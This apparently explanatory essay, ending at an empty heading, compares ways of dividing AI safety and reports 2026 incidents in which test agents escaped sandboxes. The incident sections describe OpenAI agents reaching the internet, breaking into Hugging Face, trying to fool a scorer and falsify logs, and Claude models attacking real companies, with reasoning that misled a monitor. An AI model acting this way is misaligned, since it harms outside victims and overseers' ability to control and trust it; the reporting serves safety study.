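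*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a group can also have circular preferences even when each member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula fits these preferences best when all three answers get the same score, but it then predicts 50% for each of these preferences when the true figure is 67%. Some newer methods drop the scores and look for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. In this example, that means giving each answer a third of the time.

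Even when the formula gives a clear winner, that answer may not be the majority's choice. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), under common assumptions the formula ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Suppose 100 patients compare three ways of reporting a worrying test result.

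| Ranking | Patients |
|---|---|
| Blunt, then gentle, then vague | 60 |
| Gentle, then vague, then blunt | 40 |

The blunt version gets 120 points, the gentle version 140 and the vague version 40. The reward model will therefore score the gentle version highest, although 60 of the 100 patients prefer the blunt one. If the developer had left the vague version out of the data, the blunt version would have won by 60 points to 40.

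Gentle may well be the better choice, since no patient ranks it last. But the developer has adopted a voting rule without deciding to, and the result depends on which bad answers happened to be in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a hidden rule for weighing people's welfare. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem because it doesn't specify whose preferences count either. Researchers have shown that the standard method does respect majorities under some other assumptions about who labels each pair, and that reweighting the comparisons can enforce this.

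A developer who wanted to serve both groups of patients would first have to find them. If half the labellers always prefer A and half always prefer B, the totals look the same as if no labeller had a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify such groups, but rankings of three or more can. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates a method in which a model infers a new person's scores from a few of that person's choices.

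Some errors would remain even if everyone agreed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers work under time pressure and may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the rejected answer in every pair is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or crude refusals but not about subtle truthfulness.

### Behaviour, uncertainty and written principles

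A system could also learn people's preferences by watching what they do instead of asking them to compare answers. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's behaviour to the goals that would explain it. In Russell's example, a household robot watches its owner make coffee each morning and learns that the owner wants coffee. The robot learns to help the owner get coffee, not to want coffee itself.

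Many different goals can explain the same behaviour. A patient who misses three appointments may not want treatment, may forget dates, or may live where buses rarely run. To choose between these explanations, the system needs assumptions about how rational and well informed the patient is, which it can't get from observation alone. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in emergencies, which are rare, and to what people with addictions want, since they may do things they wish they didn't.

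Russell was still fairly optimistic. People have left an enormous record of what they do and what they think about what others do, and companies have good commercial reasons to solve the problem. A risk-averse system that began with very broad guesses about human values should consult people at length before doing anything serious.

Assistance games express this caution mathematically. In these games, only the person knows the goal, but the machine's objective is to achieve it. Suppose an assistant could move a patient's operation forward. It estimates an 80% chance that this would leave the patient 10 points better off and a 20% chance that it would leave the patient 20 points worse off.

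- Moving it without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the patient will refuse if the change is bad.

By the same reasoning, a machine that is unsure of people's preferences has an incentive to let them switch it off, unlike a machine with a fixed objective. But the incentive weakens as the machine becomes more confident. At 99.9% confidence, acting alone is worth 9.97 and asking is worth 9.99, so even a slight inconvenience to the patient would outweigh the benefit. The incentive also depends on the patient's judgement. If the patient gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking is worth 8 − 12q. This falls below 4 once q exceeds a third, so an assistant that expected its patients to be wrong more often than that would stop consulting them.

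Assistance games have so far influenced theory more than products. Developers of commercial models rely more on comparisons and on written principles for how the model should behave. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements can replace some or all of the human labels. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, labels may now come from ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works.

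People can inspect a written principle more easily than a million comparisons. For example, a developer could tell the clinic's assistant to report bad news gently unless the patient asks for it bluntly, and anyone who disliked the rule would know what to object to. However, somebody has to write the principles, and the model still has to interpret words such as "gently". The model may also learn to produce answers that another model approves of.

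### Six things to align with

Gabriel separates six possible targets for alignment, which often but not always lead to the same action. Suppose a patient who is tired of physiotherapy tells the clinic's assistant to "cancel all my appointments", forgetting that one of them is a scan. Nobody has told her yet that a recent blood test was abnormal.

| Target | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Cancels everything, including the scan |
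| Expressed intentions | Cancels only the physiotherapy, because that is what she meant |
| Revealed preferences | Cancels the early appointments, because she usually misses those |
| Informed preferences | Keeps the scan and makes it sooner, because she would want that if she knew about the blood test |
| Interests | Keeps the scan and the physiotherapy, because both are good for her, although she would refuse the physiotherapy even if she knew all the facts |
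| Values | Makes sure she hears about the blood test, then lets her decide, if the relevant principle is informed consent |

Literal obedience is the worst of these targets. The patient would get what she said and not what she wanted, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The later targets avoid that problem, but they rely less on what she says and more on the assistant's judgement. By the fifth row, the assistant is overruling her for her own good.

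Preferences have other weaknesses as a target for alignment. Some people want to harm others, and people who have always been deprived may have learned to ask for little. Gabriel favours moral principles because they can combine several targets, for instance by letting people direct a system as they like unless this would harm someone else.

Gabriel argues that finding the true moral theory would not settle the choice of principles, since whoever found it could not persuade everyone else and would have to impose it. Gabriel looks instead for a fair way to choose. One option is to use principles, such as human rights, that people can accept for different reasons. Another is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position in society, and a third is to combine people's actual views by some kind of vote. Voting would bring back the problem of the blunt and gentle messages,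 though people could at least choose the voting rule openly.

### Whether value alignment is part of AI control

In Christiano's 2016 scheme, value alignment lies entirely inside AI control, the problem of getting systems to try to do the right thing.

A system could be safe without sharing human values if it obeyed an operator who gave it sensible orders, or if it were confined to a computer with no network connection. Both cases are consistent with the scheme, which classifies problems rather than solutions.

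Developers who relied on confinement might, however, lose many of AI's benefits. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets the goals of avoiding loss of control over superintelligent AI and gaining its main benefits. An assistant on an isolated computer can't email a patient's record to a stranger, but it also can't book an appointment.

A system with excellent values can still make mistakes, but preventing them is a problem for the wider field of AI safety. A clinic's AI assistant is harder to classify if it shares the patients' values and therefore disobeys the clinic's owner. It is trying to do the right thing by the patients' standards but not by the owner's. Value alignment is part of control only if the people whose values the system shares are also the people who define "the right thing".

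The scheme fails under the narrower definition of alignment in Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). That definition leaves out "figuring out which thing is right", and Christiano wanted a different term for the problem of understanding what humans want. The clinic's assistant can therefore count as aligned even though it misunderstands its patients.

The problem defined in the 2018 post overlaps with the older one, but neither contains the other. Christiano says that alignment includes clarifying what "what H wants" means, precisely enough to guide a system. Alignment therefore covers deciding whether a patient's wants include what she would want if she knew about her blood test, but not finding out that she hates physiotherapy.

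Even under the 2016 definitions, the technical half of value alignment fits inside control better than the normative half does. Patients would disagree about how bluntly to report bad news even if a nurse made every call, so the disagreement does not depend on a machine pursuing the wrong aim. However, a machine that makes all the calls gives one answer a much wider effect.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

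In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give up decisions to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

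Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei spoke in favour of handing over to AI the cases in which people's lives and safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources by a standard that could be "derived from human values". But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

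Rivals had already objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd to suggest" he wanted to "surrender human free will", Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination. He had mixed views on letting AI finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but distinguished this from government by AI. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios replied that its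 report "speaks for itself".

Altman and Amodei agree about government by AI more than their quarrel suggests. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and that Amodei used the same words later that month about handing over governance. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record but thinks the companies have no better plan.

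Some people expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this expectation a "silent consensus". "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

The case for wanting a system that shares human preferences depends on whether shared values could ever replace human oversight. Mills describes supporters as arguing that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare such a system to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if they crash less often than human drivers. The comparison is strongest where people agree on what a failure is and can count failures. A government choosing between a hospital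 and a tax cut has no equivalent of a crash rate, and the public's preferences may not form a single ranking that a system could learn.

People would also need to know that the system shared their values. A system that had them slightly wrong might mistakenly report that it had them right. It might also be confident enough to stop asking people what they want, like the assistant at 99.9% confidence. If people could still overrule the system, they could correct the mistake when they noticed it, and they could also change their minds about what they want. However, they would sometimes overrule decisions that were better than their own.

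Amodei's argument about legitimacy goes further, since it implies that even a system with perfect values should not govern. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that a ruler's more efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. A system with perfect values might well decline to govern, because people value running their own affairs. Someone who regards self-determination as one good among several could reply that saving enough lives would outweigh it.

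In practice, governing may be hard to distinguish from completing a task. Suppose an assistant ranks a clinic's waiting patients every week and the top 20 get treatment. Each ranking is a task, but after a year the assistant has chosen about 1,000 patients and has effectively set the clinic's policy on who waits. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding the systems that run their world. If nobody at the clinic understood the assistant's reasons, the owner would still have the right to change the ranking but would have little basis for doing so.

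## Failures with several causes and the 2026 test incidents

The seven leaks in the invented clinic example each had a single cause. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Each of these failures had several causes, so they are a harder test of the division into safety, control and value alignment.

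These were capability tests, often of a kind called "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a target computer and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Developers turn off the filters that normally block hacking, because otherwise they would be measuring the filters instead of the model's ability. They run the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no contact with anything outside it.

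### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the attack on the company to May, when agents in training received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. Some of them left notes for other agents on a server meant only to supply software. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. A month later, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

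The server failed under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands there and download four private code repositories.

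Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI connected the attack with its tests only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

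Outside investigators from METR spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were instructed to use one specified weakness in the target and told that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks were probably impossible to solve that way. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

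The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although The Decoder described their goal as stealing test solutions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed the scorer would check their logs and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. They therefore also looked for ways to falsify the logs. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

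METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of which appeared to be small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Both investigations concluded that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive people. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, so it may have missed subtler tampering.

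OpenAI judged the behaviour misaligned and attributed it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. It also found that training had rewarded cheating. One agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing it, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. Similar cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident.

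### Four incidents with Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three break-ins. A later Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), added a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. In all four, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which computers the model was allowed to attack.

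| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It was on a replica of the whole internet | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |
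| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target was part of the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' machines belonged to the exercise | Entered one and read a person's details, after eight failed attempts to abandon the task |

Mythos 5 had strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers showed each piece of that evidence separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the test, the model's output had clearly described only 1% that way. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the model in the test had been told that it had no internet access and the copies had not. But the model in the test never systematically checked whether it had access, even after it started looking for cryptocurrency to pay for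 a phone number, which is an unlikely part of an exercise.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these incidents, but Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled a monitor. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50% when the researchers removed those claims.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. TechSpot quotes it as admitting that there was a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

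Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported one involving Google's Gemini in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

### Mythos 5's break-in under each heading

The open connection was a failure of security and operations, and also of control in the later sense, since a sandbox is meant to limit harm whatever the model's aims are. Closing the connection would have been enough to prevent this break-in, and Anthropic believes the same of the other three. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly called the OpenAI case more a story about containment than about an attacker. But the connection can't be closed when the model needs the internet. Anthropic's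 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

The false belief about a simulation raises a question of robustness, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and a model could learn to assume that it is in one, then carry the assumption into the real world. To find out whether the belief caused the harm, Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, about the same share as without the signs. Only an explicit statement that the model was on the public internet stopped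 it from uploading the package by its original route. Removing the false belief completely would therefore probably have prevented the harm, but weakening it would not have.

Recklessness, the control failure, may have made the weaker evidence ineffective. A model that stopped whenever it was unsure if a target was real would have done no harm despite the open connection. When Anthropic gave other models the same history up to that moment, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always declined to take the next step, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. This test covered only one step, and a model that declines once may still go ahead later.

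Reliability matters because the run lasted 1,881 actions. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came just before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Adding the missing rule to the original instructions might therefore not have helped much by itself.

The internal research model's decision to stop was unreliable too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying in July that the behaviour it most wanted, stopping unprompted at a real target, had occurred only in the most recent case. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of attempts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time, but if the chances weren't independent, it might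 never stop.

A failure of value alignment is less likely. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real public repository would be wrong, and it mostly stopped when it was sure the target was real. It seems to have known what people would object to, so teaching it more about their preferences would probably not have helped.

Privacy was at risk once the model could enter the company's database. Storing less personal information there would have limited the possible harm but would not have prevented the break-in.

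Nobody intended to harm the victims, so this wasn't misuse. But the filters that guard Anthropic's public models against misuse would have blocked this session, because they react to hacking whatever the motive. They would also have made the test impossible, because the test's instructions triggered them before the model had done anything.

The security company would consider this an intrusion, whatever the model believed. The company could have protected its database by keeping the credentials out of the system that installed the package.

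### Removing one cause at a time

The entry into the database required an open connection, a model that would keep going, the absence of filters and leaked credentials. Removing any one of these would probably have prevented it. If an investigator assigned each cause the share of the harm that removing it would have prevented, each would get nearly 100%, and the total would be almost 400%. A chart that divides incidents into percentages by cause cannot show this, because its shares must add up to 100%.

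The Hugging Face attack was different because the agents had several ways out. OpenAI removed one in early July, when it blocked a flaw and switched to a fresh server without the old messages. Within two days, the agents had found another way to the internet and started a new message board. If agents have an independent 50% chance of finding each of three flaws and need only one to escape, their chance of escaping is 87.5%. Repairing one flaw lowers it only to 75%.

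Removing the impossible tasks would probably have done more, since those tasks dominated the message board. But it is hard to be sure that a large set of tasks contains no impossible ones. Changing the agents' behaviour also looks promising. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and surrounding software from its coding product reduced the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

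To test models' willingness to attack separately from their skill, Anthropic built a simulation of the attack in which breaking in was deliberately easy. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarded cheating contributed to the real attack, although a simplified simulation can't show how much.

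### Nested problems and mixed incidents

Mythos 5's break-in involved security, robustness and control at once, so not every incident fits into exactly one of these categories.

The 2016 division was meant to group research problems, and one incident can involve several of them. In practice, companies also label incidents, and the label affects who responds. In June, OpenAI's staff handled the agents' activity as a network alert, and the importance of the messages between agents wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI now plans a procedure that brings in alignment and safety staff as well as security staff, because such behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories.

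The headings still help to separate incidents that would look similar to their victims. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were breaking the rules, so theirs is the clearest control failure. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but thought it had permission. In replays, it engaged with the real website about 69% of the time, and about 23% when a notice there said access was not permitted. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced this to zero. Under Christiano's 2018 definition, Opus 4.7 could arguably count as aligned but careless. Clear rules about permitted targets might have prevented its attack, but they didn't stop the OpenAI agents.

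### Which problems shrink as models improve

If more capable models made all these failures rarer, developers could solve them simply by building better models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety tests with a general measure of capability, and found that many of the safety scores correlated strongly with it. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Such gains are still useful, since a model that misreads fewer forms does less harm. But they would probably have come without safety research, so research money may do more good on problems that greater capability doesn't solve.

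Anthropic's later tests suggest that recklessness is one of those problems. In one simulation, models could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside its stated limits. In another, they couldn't finish ordinary technical jobs without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
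| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. If both results closely followed general capability, the columns would rank the models in much the same order or in reverse. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the rates are uncertain because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that these environments were simulated. Still, Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, never tried to leave the sandbox but took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 did.

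Anthropic made a more direct comparison within one model's training. It took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training. It did so partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the alternative more usable.

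More effort can make this kind of failure more likely. OpenAI found that its agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as the task got harder and as they reasoned more. Persistence helps agents complete tasks that have a legitimate solution, but it also gives them more time to find an illegitimate one when no legitimate solution exists.

Greater capability also weakens the other defences. The agents at OpenAI escaped through previously unknown flaws. A less skilled model with the same disregard for the rules might have stayed inside the sandbox, and OpenAI might have concluded that the sandbox was secure.

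## Other ways of dividing AI safety

Christiano's division groups research problems by how specific they are. Other researchers have divided the field by the cause of a failure, the kind of work that might prevent it, or the harm that results. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, the cause was misalignment, the work that might have prevented it included better monitoring, and the harm was a cyberattack.

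### Sorting by cause

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where the development process went wrong. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans offices. If the designer gives it the wrong objective, it may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If the designer knows the right objective but can only occasionally check whether the robot is meeting it, the robot may learn to throw out stray sweet wrappers and then do the same with a stray phone. Even with the right objective, it may try a wet mop on an electrical socket while it is still learning.

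This division helps an engineer find the stage that needs repair, but it leaves out harm that people cause on purpose. The paper lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy separately, as "related problems in safety". It also notes that people often use "AI safety" in public discussions to mean preventing accidents, a narrower meaning than Christiano's.

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive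 brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

Structural risk is the risk of harm that no single person or system intends, but that arises from competition, incentives or institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. For example, AI might help one country track another's nuclear submarines. The second country could then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if its intentions were good and neither side used AI in the fighting.

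Suppose 20 clinics compete for patients by answering mail quickly. Each has 1,000 patients, lets an AI assistant send records without human approval, and leaks five records a year. One clinic brings back approval and stops leaking, but it replies more slowly, and 800 of its patients move to the other clinics. If those clinics keep leaking at the same rate per patient, the yearly total falls only from 100 to 99. Requiring approval at all 20 clinics would prevent nearly all the leaks, because no clinic would lose patients by complying.

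A 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues divides AI risks into four areas, mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Nobody intends harm in the other two areas, mistakes and structural risks, which differ in that mistakes do their damage quickly and structural risks build up over a long time. The paper groups together risks that call for similar countermeasures, and it stresses that the areas overlap and don't cover everything.

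Their definition of structural risk is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, covering only harm that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system. The Uber crash would probably not qualify, since leaving the brake enabled might have prevented it. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, a harm can be an accident and still have structural causes.

The word "accident" is also disputed. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk (x-risk) on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that harm from negligence lies between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the same crashes,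 which killed 346 people, to show how competition leads companies to take shortcuts. Boeing can be at fault even if competition contributed to the crashes. A regulator that looked only at competition might punish nobody, but punishing Boeing alone might leave the next manufacturer under the same pressure.

### Sorting by kind of work

In 2015 Russell and colleagues divided research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ."

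Suppose a developer proves that the clinic's assistant will send records only to addresses on an approved list, assuming the list is correct. Even if the proof is sound, the assistant can still do harm. The list may be out of date, which makes the assumption φ false, or the requirement ψ may be badly chosen, so that it allows the assistant to send one patient's record to another patient on the list. Both are failures of validity. Security would keep an outsider from adding an address, and control would let a clerk stop the assistant after it had started.

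This division shows exactly what a proof leaves open, but φ and ψ are hard to write down for an assistant that reads ordinary letters. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a requirement captures what people find desirable, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition.

In 2018, DeepMind researchers proposed dividing AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories. Specification means making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions, and robustness means keeping it within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means making sure that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. The scheme suits engineers building a system, but it has no obvious place for the problem of an operator with bad intentions, whose system may be well specified,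 robust and easy to understand.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the work into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring includes detecting malicious use, checking whether a model's confidence is justified, and searching for hidden backdoors or unexpected abilities. Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use AI. During the Cold War, for example, nuclear weapons were reliable, but misunderstandings and political turmoil still brought the world close to catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want researchers to build AI tools that repair insecure software and help leaders make better forecasts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this division gives "safety" a wider scope than *Concrete Problems* did by adding monitoring and systemic effects.

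In a 2019 talk, Christiano said that making AI go well requires three things: AI systems must be aligned, they must be competent, and society must be able to cope with their impacts. He applied the idea of an "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, only to alignment, because companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems competent. This division makes it clear where a company might do too little, but its third category is very broad and covers everything from unemployment to war.

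### Sorting by kind of harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* first divides risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Within these categories, it divides them mostly by kind of harm, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and effects on jobs.

A list of harms is convenient for governments, which already have separate departments for health, employment and computer security. It is less useful to someone choosing a remedy, because the same harm can have several causes. The report puts cyberattacks under malicious use, but the attack on Hugging Face would belong with malfunctions if sorted by cause, because no person intended it.

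### Where each scheme puts the seven problems

In the table, "control" and "value alignment" have their 2016 meanings. Entries in italics follow from a scheme's definitions, although its creators didn't place the problem there explicitly. A blank means the scheme has no category for the problem.

| Scheme | Misuse | Robustness | Reliability | Security | Privacy | Control | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
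| Verification, validity, security, control (2015) | Law and ethics; security | Validity; security | *Verification* | Security | Law and ethics | Validity; control | Validity |
| Accidents, with related problems apart (2016) | Apart, as "abuse" | Accidents; hostile inputs apart | *Accidents* | Apart | Apart | Accidents | *Accidents* |
| Specification, robustness, assurance (2018) | | Robustness | *Robustness* | *Robustness, in part* | | Specification | *Specification* |
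| Accidents, misuse, structure (2019) | Misuse | Accidents | *Accidents* | | Structure | *Accidents* | *Accidents* |
| Alignment, competence, coping (2019) | *Coping* | *Competence* | *Competence* | | | Alignment | *Alignment; competence* |
| Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety (2021) | Monitoring | Robustness | Monitoring | Systemic safety; monitoring | Outside its scope | Alignment | Alignment |
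| Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks (2025) | Misuse | *Mistakes; misuse* | *Mistakes* | A remedy for misuse and misalignment | Structural risks, for surveillance | Misalignment | *Misalignment* |
| Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks (2026) | Malicious use | *Malfunctions* | Malfunctions | | | Malfunctions | *Malfunctions* |

Privacy's category varies the most from one scheme to another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat its erosion as structural because AI makes data easier to collect and sell, which can harm people even if nobody obviously misuses the technology. This fits the sale of Character.AI's chats fairly well, but not a model that repeats one patient's medical history to another.

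Security is hard to place in schemes that sort problems by cause because it is mostly a form of protection. Shah and colleagues use it against both outsiders who might steal a model's weights and a misaligned model, which they propose to treat like an untrusted employee.

### Disagreements that are only about sorting

Some of the differences in the table arise only because people use the same word in different senses. Russell and colleagues use "control" to mean that people can still intervene after a system has started. They put value alignment under validity, a system's willingness to accept correction under control, and secure containers for dangerous systems under security. Christiano puts value alignment under control, but this doesn't contradict their scheme because he means something different by the word.

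The CoinRun agent, which learned to go right instead of fetching the coin, shows how the classification of a safety problem can depend on the rule used to sort it. At DeepMind, Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) built simple test environments for AI agents, each with a reward that the agent could observe and a hidden measure of how well it really behaved. They classed a problem as robustness if the two matched and as specification if they differed.

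The CoinRun agent's reward matched what the developers wanted, so by this rule its failure was a lack of robustness, whereas under the 2016 definitions it was a control problem. Researchers using either classification could agree on what happened and try the same remedy, moving the coin during training.

The label can still affect who works on a problem. A team responsible for robustness might test the agent on blurred images and never check what goal it was pursuing. That is a reason to write the team's instructions carefully, but it doesn't make either definition wrong.

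Other disagreements would remain even if everyone defined terms such as "accident" the same way. For example, people could still disagree about whether more careful engineers at Uber would have left the brake on, or whether the company would have replaced them with people who switched it off. If the company would have replaced them, training engineers would not do much good without new rules for the industry.

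### What the 2016 division leaves out

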